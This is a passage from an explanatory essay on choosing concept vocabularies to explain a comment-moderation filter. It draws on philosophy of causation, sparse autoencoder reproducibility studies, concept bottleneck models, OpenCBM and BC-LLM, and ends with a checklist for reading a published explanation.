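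So the premise that nothing picks out a vocabulary is too strong. The filter's responses, together with ordinary facts about how people edit text, favour the original list over both alternatives. This doesn't show that the alternatives are false, but they are awkward to use for working out what would happen if someone changed a comment.

### The right level of detail

In *Mental Causation* (1992), Stephen Yablo proposed choosing between broad and narrow causes by whether they are proportionate to the effect, meaning that they include what was needed and little that wasn't. In his example, a pigeon named Sophie has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle is both scarlet and red, but its redness is the better candidate for the cause, because Sophie would also have pecked at a crimson triangle.

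"Uses the word 'idiot'" is too narrow as the cause of the removal of "You are an idiot", because the filter would also remove "You are a fool". "Breaks a rule of politeness" is too broad, because the comment about the damn bus also does that and stays up. "Insults a person" is about right. Proportionality therefore gives an objective reason to prefer one level of detail, at least once the question is clear.

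But proportionality can also lead to odd choices. For the stricter filter, which removes anything with at least 1 point, the proportionate cause is "insults a person or uses profanity", an either-or property that looks rather like "grue". A label proxy such as "is unacceptable to the filter" is as proportionate to removal as any cause can be, so an auditor would have to rule out such proxies first.

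Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern (2019), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, define more precisely when a coarse account is true of a detailed one. Their definition requires a map, written τ, that turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the coarse one. In simplified form, the coarse account is an abstraction of the detailed one if, for every allowed change,

τ(result of the change in the detailed model) = result of the matching change in the coarse model

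In other words, changing the detailed model and then summarising it must give the same result as summarising it and then changing the summary.

In the original filter, "insults a person" passes because every insult adds 2 points, whether it is to somebody's intelligence or to their appearance. In the filter that adds 3 points for one and 1 for the other, the coarse concept fails because the effect of adding an insult depends on which kind it is. Spirtes and Richard Scheines described the same problem with total cholesterol, which is the sum of two types that affect the heart differently, so raising total cholesterol has no single effect.

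The definition also shows why it is easy to confuse whether an explanation is true with whether it suits the reader's purpose. Suppose another filter adds 3 points for insults to intelligence and 2.5 for insults to appearance, and removes any comment that scores 2 or more. If it scores nothing else, "the filter removes comments that insult a person" describes its decisions exactly, but no single weight for insults reproduces its scores exactly. Someone whose comment was removed can rely on that description without being misled, but an engineer who wants to adjust the points can't. The reader's purpose determines whether an explanation has to match the decisions or the scores, and the filter determines whether it does.

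### What remains relative

The argument is right that every statement of a fact needs a vocabulary, but it doesn't follow that the fact itself depends on the vocabulary. A room at 20 degrees Celsius is just as warm when its temperature is given as 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Likewise, the filter gives "You are an idiot" 2 points whatever anybody calls the reason.

The weak thesis describes the two formulas for the original filter well, one with a positive weight on profanity and one with a negative weight. As with the two temperature scales, neither is truer, because both formulas give every possible comment the same score. The choice between them depends on what somebody wants to know. Someone wondering whether to delete a swear word is better off with the original list, while someone comparing comments with the same number of violations may prefer the other.

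The strong thesis fails for the filter that reacts only to mentions of identity groups. On the nastier site, an explanation based on insults matches 95% of the removal decisions, but it predicts a score of 0.77 for "You are an idiot", which the filter scores 0.2. "The Welsh idiots upstairs are singing again" is also an insult, and the filter scores it 0.8. A formula that uses only the concept "insults a person" must give both comments the same score, however complicated it is. The explanation based on mentions of identity groups is therefore truer, and changing the vocabulary can't make the two equally true.

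A relativist might reply that the explanation based on insults is true in its own way, because insulting comments on that site do score 0.54 higher on average. That fact answers the question of which comments on the site get high scores, but not the question of what the filter reacts to. This defence requires only the weak thesis, since each question still has true and false answers.

Rankings are a better case for the relativist. In the 1970s, the philosopher David Miller showed that translating two false theories into a different vocabulary can reverse which one is closer to the truth. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. One forecaster says it is cool, rainy and windy, which is wrong on one count. Another says it is cool, dry and still, which is wrong on all three. Miller then called weather "Minnesotan" if it is hot exactly when it is rainy, and "Arizonan" if it is hot exactly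 when it is windy. In these terms, the weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. The first forecast becomes cool, not Minnesotan and not Arizonan, which has three errors, while the second becomes cool, Minnesotan and Arizonan, which has one.

Concept weights can reverse in the same way. Suppose two auditors both get the filter's weights wrong:

| | Weights on insults and profanity | Total error in the weights | Weights on number of rule-breaking features and profanity | Total error in the weights |
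|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter | 2, 1 | – | 2, −1 | – |
| Auditor A | 3, 2 | 2 | 3, −1 | 1 |
| Auditor B | 2, 2.5 | 1.5 | 2, 0.5 | 1.5 |

Auditor B's weights are closer to the truth in the original vocabulary, and Auditor A's are closer in the other, so the question of whose weights are better has no answer independent of vocabulary. Their predictions, however, are the same in both vocabularies. For the three comments about the idiot, the bus and the fool, A's scores are too high by 1, 1 and 2 points, and B's by 0, 1.5 and 1.5, so B has the smaller total error. Which auditor predicts better does depend on the comments. A would do better on a site where most comments swear without insulting anybody.

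### Whether the model's own features settle the question

So far, the filter's outputs have been the only evidence. If the filter is a neural network and the website gives the auditor access to it, its internals might supply a vocabulary that the model itself uses. Many researchers have hoped to find one with sparse autoencoders. At a chosen point in the network, each piece of text corresponds to a list of numbers, h. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, e₁, e₂ and so on, and rewrites every such list as

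h ≈ b + z₁e₁ + z₂e₂ + …

where b is constant and most of the z values are zero. Each direction is a feature, which people or a language model then name, as GPT-5.1 did for Wedgwood and colleagues.

If networks had a vocabulary of their own and sparse autoencoders found it, repeated runs should find the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, with the same data in the same order but different random starting values. They matched one autoencoder's roughly 32,000 features with the other's and counted a feature as shared if it had a close counterpart. Only 42% were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

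The unshared features were not all noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored highly when tested. Its counterpart in the other run responded to fragments of longer words. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs, about 35% of features still appeared in only one. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the network's internal space, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

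Dictionaries of different sizes also contain different features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries for GPT-2 Small with between 768 and 98,304 features. Adding certain features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one reduced its errors, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. But many features in the larger dictionaries were combinations. A second autoencoder, trained on the features themselves, split the "Einstein" feature into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

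Leask and colleagues illustrate the problem with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, for red, green, blue, circle, square and triangle. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Each dictionary can be translated into the other, since something is blue exactly when it is a blue circle, a blue square or a blue triangle. The six-feature dictionary is smaller, but it uses two features to describe each shape instead of one, and training rewards using few features at a time. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

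Several groups have since disputed how bad the disagreement is. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features from different runs on a language model, using TopK, a type of autoencoder that allows a fixed number of active features. This is compatible with the 30% and 42%, which are shares of features that pass a threshold rather than averages. In their tests on synthetic data built from 16 known features, TopK recovered the true features with a score of 0.97, against 0.63 for an older type. On real language models, however, Paulo and Belrose had found the older type more stable than TopK.

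Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 that differed only in their starting values. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, a higher figure perhaps partly because the dictionary was smaller and the definition of a match less demanding. Removing the features that almost never reappeared changed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. These unstable features often responded to word fragments or punctuation, but as a group they covered much the same region of the network's internal space in each run. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore attribute much of the disagreement between runs to different choices of axes for one shared region. The comment filter's two lists similarly contain the same information in different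 mixtures.

More data also helps dictionaries arrive at the same features, though they can work similarly well long before they do. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared small training runs with one on 500 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads. With 5 million tokens, an autoencoder for the model Gemma-2-2B reconstructed the network's internal numbers nearly as well as the full run, but only 2% of its features strictly matched. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. They also prove that, given enough data, training on a sample leads to the same features as training on all of it. The proof assumes that the best dictionary is unique, which is the point in dispute.

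Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer the strongest case for a privileged vocabulary. They assume that some dictionary describes the internal representation of every text exactly, using at most K features for each, and that the texts are varied enough to include every combination of K features at independently varying strengths. They prove that, under these assumptions, no other exact dictionary can use fewer than K features per text, and any exact dictionary with fewer features in total must use at least 2K features for some text.

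This theorem doesn't apply to the coloured shapes because they aren't varied enough. No shape in the example is both red and blue, and each feature is either present or absent. If a shape could be faintly blue and very square, or strongly blue and roughly square, a single "blue square" feature could not describe both.

Peng and colleagues give an informal version of the argument for ordinary words. Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day might invent the word "sidewalktree" to save effort. But to describe a tree in a field, they would also need a word such as "nosidewalk", so they would have been better off with "tree" and "sidewalk". This gives a reason other than habit to prefer some words over others, and Peng and colleagues suggest that it may help explain why so many languages have words for the same basic things. The argument also counts against using "is consistent" as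 a concept for comments. On a site where most comments are polite, you would need it to describe nearly every comment, but you would rarely need "uses profanity".

They tested the theory on two models that turn text into embeddings, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a close match in every larger dictionary. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of features matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis. Some broad features, such as "starts with the letter a", split into narrower ones in medium-sized dictionaries and reappeared in the largest. Overall, the matches were considerably better than earlier results suggested. But about 30% of the features in the 4,096-entry dictionaries lacked a close match in at least one larger dictionary, and the tests don't show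 that the exact dictionary in the theorem exists. Neither model makes decisions the way a comment filter does.

Even a unique dictionary would not fully settle the choice of concepts. Somebody has to name the features, and "angry" and "passionate" might both fit the same one. The network may also represent a property without using it in the decision, so the auditor would still have to remove a feature and see whether the score changed. A list of 131,072 features would not help someone who wants to know why their comment disappeared. Any shorter summary would be coarser, and the auditor would have to test it too.

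### Choosing the vocabulary for the reader

If the right explanation depends on the question, giving different people different explanations can be a strength. A commenter wants to know what to change and can learn that from "your comment insults a person." A moderator who handles appeals may need separate concepts for the various kinds of insult. A regulator may ask about something neither set of concepts covers, such as whether the filter treats a dialect differently. A single list of concepts for all three would probably be too long for the commenter and too coarse for the regulator.

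Learned dictionaries may be useful here even if they aren't unique. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are better at discovering unknown concepts than at detecting known ones. An auditor could search a dictionary for features that predict removal, describe the promising ones in plain language, and keep those that pass the edited-text test.

The main danger is that whoever tailors the explanation can use the audience as an excuse for a misleading one. The law students who saw bail rules that left out race also received an explanation suited to their expectations. The weak thesis does not support that practice, because the students wanted to know which features the model used and got a misleading answer.

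A website that publishes several explanations of its filter could reduce the danger by ensuring that they all predict the same output for any given comment, and by publishing how the concepts in each list correspond to those in the others. The commenter's "insults a person" would then be the sum of the moderator's five kinds of insult, and anybody could check that the two lists agree. The regulator's question about dialect would need its own test, comparing the scores of the same comment written in both dialects.

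## What a concept weight can be taken to say

Whichever list the website publishes, its readers have to decide what they can conclude from a line such as "insults a person: 2". It could support any of four claims, each needing more evidence than the one before.

The weakest claim is that the concept helps to predict the labels. "Reveals private information" meets this standard if adding it to a formula improves the formula's predictions of the moderators' decisions on new comments. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, build this standard into their definition of a concept. A candidate belongs in a set only if adding it lowers the expected error once there are enough examples, and the set must also beat a model without concepts when examples are few. A concept can meet this standard very well while nearly restating the label, as "how unacceptable the comment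 is" would.

A stronger claim is that the concept helps to imitate the model. To test this, we compare how closely the explanation matches the model's outputs with and without the concept, on texts not used in the fit. "Reveals private information" fails this test, because the filter leaves up a stranger's home address.

The claim that changing the concept changes the output is even stronger. "Insults a person" explained 81% of the variance in the second filter's scores on the nastier site, yet deleting an insult there doesn't change the score. To support this claim, an auditor has to edit comments and run the filter on both versions, which estimates the causal concept effect. Comparing existing texts is a poor substitute, since even the best matching method in LIBERTy confused related concepts.

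The strongest claim is that the model computes with the concept. Suppose the website's filter gives 2 points to any comment that contains a word from a list of 400 insults. Deleting the insult from an ordinary comment lowers its score by 2 points, so the effect is real. But "Don't call yourself an idiot" also gets 2 points, and "You absolute walnut" gets none, because the filter looks up words. To show that a neural network computes with insults, an auditor would have to find the internal state that represents them, change it directly, and get the same result as from editing the text, as definitions of causal abstraction require. The state would also have to correctly reflect whether comments like those two are insults. In a bottleneck model, the formula uses a number named "insults a person" by design, but an auditor would still have to show that the number measures this. Leakage measures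 help with that.

A weight of zero doesn't refute any of the stronger claims. For example, anger raises the first filter's score by 1.4 points on average, but its weight is 0 when insults are also on the list.

### Errors in the scores

Even a complete list gives the wrong weights if the scores are wrong. In the simplest case, where one concept has random scoring errors and is unrelated to the others, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar give the estimated weight as

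true weight × V / (V + V_error)

Here V is the variance of the correct scores and V_error is the variance of the errors. The weight shrinks toward zero as the errors grow. When concepts tend to occur together, the errors also distort the other weights.

The original filter shows how much this can matter. Half of the comments insult somebody, and 60% of those and 20% of the rest contain profanity. The scorer gets profanity right but marks some comments wrongly for insults, at random:

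| Insult scores that are wrong | Weight on insults | Weight on profanity | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 10% | 1.49 | 1.34 | 80% |
| 20% | 1.06 | 1.57 | 65% |

With an error rate of one in five, profanity appears more important than insults, although it adds half as many points. Part of the effect of insults is credited to profanity because the two occur together, just as happens when a concept is missing. Adding more comments would not correct this. Error rates like these are quite possible, since language models often disagreed about the same principle in Clifford and colleagues' tests.

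### How much of the model a list covers

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a completeness score for a set of concepts:

completeness = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance)

A_model is the model's accuracy, and A_chance is the accuracy of guessing. A_concepts is the best accuracy the model reaches when its internal representation is replaced with the concept scores, which a small trained network converts back into the form the rest of the model expects. If a filter agrees with the moderators on 80% of comments, guessing gets 50%, and the concept scores get 77%, completeness is (77 − 50)/(80 − 50), or 0.9.

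The score measures how much useful information the concepts preserve, and many lists can preserve all of it. The formula about autumn and bicycles would score 1. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version of this result in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. If a network's internal representations fill only m dimensions and its last step is a weighted sum, m random concepts are enough to reproduce every prediction exactly. Since m may be far smaller than the number of values in the representation, a fairly short list of meaningless concepts could appear complete. On an image dataset with 100 classes, several published kinds of bottleneck did only slightly better than equally long lists of random concepts.

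OpenCBM, a system from Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Explain via Any Concept*, lets a user choose the list after training and measures what it leaves out. It is an image classifier, trained so that its internal features line up with those of CLIP, a model that represents images and phrases in the same numerical space. For each class c, the classifier's last layer holds a list of numbers, v_c, that determines how strongly an image's features count toward the class. OpenCBM rebuilds v_c from the CLIP embeddings t₁, t₂ and so on of whatever phrases the user supplies:

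v_c = α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ + … + αₖtₖ + R_c

The concept weights α are chosen to make the remainder R_c as small as possible. If R_c is large, the program searches a long list of candidate phrases for the one whose embedding is closest in direction to R_c, subtracts that phrase's share, and repeats.

An explanation can change with its vocabulary. On photographs of 200 bird species, Tan and colleagues rebuilt the classifier from random samples of a list with about 50 phrases per species. Accuracy was 44.1% with 5% of the phrases, 80.3% with 10% and 82.9% with 20%, compared with 83.3% for the original classifier. When they went from three phrases per species to five, the weights on the old phrases changed to accommodate the new ones. Accuracy on one bird, the yellow-breasted chat, rose from 50% to 94.4%.

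But 10% of that list is about 1,000 phrases, and the CLIP embeddings contain 1,024 numbers. Random phrases should give about the same accuracy at that length, so high accuracy is no evidence that the names fit. Some names clearly don't fit. The phrases for three of the birds, one of them Chuck-will's-widow, include "widow is slightly flattened" and "small, black and white spider". The language model that wrote them apparently described a spider instead of the bird.

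The search for missing concepts has the same weakness. For the yellow-breasted chat, one of the first phrases it proposed was "melodious song", although the classifier receives only photographs. The phrase's embedding probably happened to fill the gap because CLIP places it near pictures of songbirds, though Tan and colleagues suggest that such findings could inspire experts. With a comment filter, a wrong suggestion such as "is sarcastic" would look plausible.

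OpenCBM can't explain a filter that already exists, because the classifier has to be trained to match CLIP. An auditor can still study the remainder, as OpenCBM does, by fitting a formula to the filter's scores and reading the comments with the largest errors.

### Whether the scores mean what their names say

Many bottlenecks are built by freezing an existing network and training a layer that converts its internal values into concept scores. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested such models on synthetic images made by other researchers, each showing one object with a known shape, colour and texture. The images come with correct concept labels, and the rule for getting from the concepts to the 36 classes was known, so Schmalwasser and colleagues could replace the model's learned final step with that rule. If the scores measure the concepts they are named after, this replacement should not make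 the model perform worse.

| Source of the concept labels used in training | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, learned final step | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task's own images, correct labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Visually different images, correct labels | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Task's own images, 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Task's own images, labels from CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
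| Task's own images, labels from Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The learned final step gets nearly every class right in every row, so the failures don't show up in class accuracy. The last row is the most extreme. Grounding DINO, an object detector that works from text descriptions, rarely detected these concepts when they were present. Its concept accuracy is probably high because most concepts are absent from any given image.

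Schmalwasser and colleagues trace the failures to two causes, one of which is a change of data, where a concept such as "striped" looks different in the training images than in the concept images. They measured this change without concept labels by training a simple classifier to tell the two collections apart. The better the classifier did, the more errors the concept scores contained, with a correlation above 0.9. An auditor could similarly test whether a program can tell the site's comments from those used to check the concept scorer.

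The other cause is systematic labelling errors, such as marking "boat" wherever there is water. Random errors did little damage here because these models learn to predict the labels from the network's internal values, and random mistakes average out in training. Random errors did shrink the weights on insults, because the auditor's formula takes the faulty scores themselves as inputs, where the mistakes do not average out.

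Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest ranking labelling programs by how strongly their errors correlate with the network's internal values. Grounding DINO ranked best of three by this measure, but its labels produced the 4% in the table, so the ranking alone is not a safe guide. The swap is more convincing, but it requires knowing the model's rule, which is unknown for a black box.

An auditor can test the automatic scores on a target whose weights are known. They score 300 comments by hand, use the hand scores to compute a made-up target such as 3 × insult + 1 × profanity, and fit a formula to that target using the automatic scores. If the fitted weights aren't close to 3 and 1, they shouldn't trust the automatic scores on the real filter.

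### How many lists would do

A researcher can try to find every explanation instead of defending one. Canizales and colleagues used their program to search for minimal sets of concepts that preserve or change an image classifier's answer, and found that a single image can have hundreds or thousands of such sets.

The total depends heavily on how the program erases a concept from the network's internal representation. One of their three methods makes the representation perpendicular to the erased concept while preserving the scores of the others. Another, SpLiCE, rebuilds the representation from a few concepts and leaves one out. The third, LEACE, makes the smallest change after which no linear classifier can detect the concept. For pictures of cars that one network classified correctly, the average number of minimal sets whose erasure changed the answer was:

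| Search procedure | Perpendicular | SpLiCE | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 250 steps | 8 | 16 | 3 |
| The same, then trying each set on the other images | 1,602 | 56 | 167 |
| All sets of one or two concepts | 3.5 | 10 | 259 |

Each erasure method finds the most sets under one of the search procedures. Comment filters have a milder form of this problem, since an editor can remove the insult from "Shut up, you damn fool" by deleting only "fool" or by also deleting "shut up".

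The results were more stable when the images changed. Canizales and colleagues split the images of each behaviour in half, and in most cases the most frequent sets in the two halves largely agreed. For most behaviours, ten sets or fewer covered every image. But even widely applicable sets could be odd. One of the top five for ships consisted of "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea".

To make the search feasible, the program assumes that restoring an erased concept never turns the classifier away from its original answer. A filter that removes insults unless they are aimed at politicians would break this assumption. It leaves up "The minister is an idiot" and would also leave up a version with both the insult and the politician erased, but it would remove the comment if only the insult were restored.

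An auditor can also report a range instead of a single weight, as Fisher, Rudin and Dominici did for COMPAS with their measure, model class reliance. Take the second filter, whose score is 0.2 + 0.6 × "mentions an identity group", and an auditor who accepts any formula whose explained variance is within five percentage points of the best:

| Site and list of concepts | Best weight on insults | Range of acceptable weights |
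|---|---|---|
| First site, insults and group mentions | 0 | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Nastier site, insults and group mentions | 0 | −0.31 to 0.31 |
| Nastier site, insults only | 0.54 | 0.41 to 0.67 |

The range is wider on the nastier site because insults and group mentions nearly always occur together there, so the formula can use one in place of the other. Reporting a single weight would hide this. The last row shows a limit of the method, since the true weight of 0 lies well outside the range when group mentions are missing from the list.

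### Sampling whole lists

*Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) introduces BC-LLM, which lets the concept vocabulary vary by sampling many concept lists and reports how often each concept appears in them.

The program starts by having a language model extract short phrases from every text, such as "diabetes" from a clinical note. It uses the phrases that best predict the label to get a first list of concepts, each worded as a yes-or-no question. It then improves the list one place at a time:

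1. It drops one concept and splits the labelled texts at random into two halves.
2. Using the first half, it finds the phrases that best predict what the remaining concepts miss.
3. The language model reads these phrases, proposes ten replacement concepts and gives each a probability.
4. The language model scores the texts on all ten.
5. The program picks a candidate and decides whether to accept it, using the second half.

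In its basic form, with one candidate, the last step accepts the new list with probability

min(1, P(second-half labels | new list) / P(second-half labels | current list))

Each P is the probability that a formula using that list gives to the actual labels in the second half, with weights fitted to the first. A new list that gives those labels a higher probability always replaces the old one, and a list that gives them 40% of the old probability replaces it 40% of the time. Accepting some worse lists keeps the program from stopping at the first good one, and over many steps the program should visit each list in proportion to the support for it. The version with ten candidates adjusts the formula to account for the probabilities that the language model gave.

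The split lets the second half of the data correct concepts that the language model proposed using the first half. If the model had no information from the data, most of its proposals would be irrelevant. If it had information from all of the data, every proposal would count as already correct under the theory and be accepted, even the bad ones. The program can also ask only for concepts that predict "Y", without revealing what the label means, which should make it harder for the language model to propose label proxies.

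To test whether BC-LLM finds the right concepts, Feng and colleagues took real hospital notes and invented an outcome for each patient based on five concepts. Drinking, unemployment and retirement each added 4 to the log-odds of the outcome, recreational drug use added 5, and smoking subtracted 4. They did not tell the language model, GPT-4o mini, what the outcome was. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted the outcome as well as a model given the five true concepts, and it recovered those concepts better than two other methods that use language models. The concept lists had six places, so even a list with all five true concepts could include one that had no effect on the outcome.

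With more notes, the sampled lists concentrated on the true concepts, but the wording of some kept varying. Several versions of the smoking concept continued to appear because, in these data, the patients who smoke now are nearly the same as those whose notes mention a history of smoking. Feng and colleagues call this "both expected and desired", and it reflects the uncertainty better than a single wording would. It also makes the frequencies easy to misread. If four versions of smoking each appear in a quarter of the lists, a reader who ignores everything below 50% will miss smoking altogether, although it may be in every list. Counting the lists that contain at least one version avoids this problem.

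Feng and colleagues also used BC-LLM with a hospital team that wanted to predict which heart failure patients would be readmitted. The team's existing model, based on laboratory results and similar tables, had an AUC of 0.60. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random readmitted patient above a random patient who wasn't readmitted, and guessing gives 0.5. BC-LLM added four concepts from the discharge notes, trained on 1,000 patients, and reached 0.64 on 500 others. The 95% interval, 0.58 to 0.70, includes the old model's score, though Feng and colleagues call the new result substantially better. Four clinicians rated the relevance of the concepts without knowing which method had produced them. BC-LLM's concepts averaged 2.5 out of 3, and those of the other methods averaged 2.1 or less.

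Some of the concepts and their frequencies:

| Concept in the discharge notes | Share of lists |
|---|---|
| History of drug use | 0.76 |
| Complex medical history | 0.59 |
| Hypertension | 0.47 |
| Follow-up appointments scheduled | 0.29 |
| Substance dependence | 0.06 |

"Substance dependence" may look negligible only because "history of drug use" takes its place. All ten published shares match multiples of 1/17 to two decimal places, which suggests that they come from only 17 lists. Each list differs from the one before by at most one concept, so the 17 are far from independent, and the difference between 0.47 and 0.59 means very little.

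According to Feng and colleagues, concepts such as scheduled appointments pointed to measures the hospital could try. That is a reasonable suggestion, but the study shows only that the notes help predict readmission. Patients who leave with an appointment may differ from the others in many ways, and only a trial could show whether booking more appointments keeps people out of hospital.

BC-LLM comes with a proof that, as the number of texts grows, the sampled concept lists converge on the best one, even if the language model's prior is poor. The proof assumes that one list, ignoring the order of its concepts, beats every other by a fixed margin. It also assumes that the language model always has some minimum chance of proposing a concept that belongs on that list. If it never proposes "is written in dialect", that concept cannot appear in the explanation, however many texts there are.

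The assumption of a single best list excludes the most troublesome cases. The filter's two formulas, with +1 and −1 on profanity, predict every comment equally well, so neither is the single best. The smoking concepts are nearly tied. When lists are tied, the data can't determine how often each appears, and the frequencies depend on which wordings the language model tends to propose. A high frequency for one of several equivalent concepts may therefore reflect the tendencies of GPT-4o mini more than the content of the notes.

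### Reading a published explanation

Suppose the website publishes an explanation of its original filter with a weight of 1.5 on "insults a person" and 1.3 on "uses profanity", and reports that the formula explains 80% of the variance in the scores. A reader could check it in this order:

1. Find out what the formula predicts. Here it predicts the filter's own scores, so the weights are at least about the filter. If it predicted the moderators' decisions, they would describe the moderators.
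2. Read the comments with the largest errors. Among them are comments that the filter scores at 2 and the formula at 0.1. They contain insults that the scorer missed.
3. Score a sample again by hand. One in ten of the insult scores is wrong. With correct scores, the weights become 2 and 1, and the formula explains everything.
4. Ask whether anybody could score each concept without first deciding whether to remove the comment. "Insults a person" and "uses profanity" both pass.
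5. Fit the formula again with a second list of concepts and with other comments. If the list gains "mentions an identity group" and "is about football", both get a weight of 0 and the other weights stay put.
6. Edit some comments and run the filter on them. Deleting the insults lowers the score by 2 points each time, and deleting the profanity lowers it by 1.

After these checks, the reader can tell a commenter that taking out the insult will lower the score by 2 points, and that taking out only the profanity won't get a comment past the filter if it also insults somebody. To say that the filter uses the concept of an insult and doesn't just look up words, the reader would need access to its internals, or at least tests with comments like "Don't call yourself an idiot".

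Most readers have only the published page, which may be enough for the first and fourth checks. The others need the comments, the scores or the filter itself. From the page, a reader could safely conclude only that comments with insults or profanity tend to get higher scores on this site. They couldn't tell which of the two matters more, because 1.5 and 1.3 are close and nobody has checked the scores.
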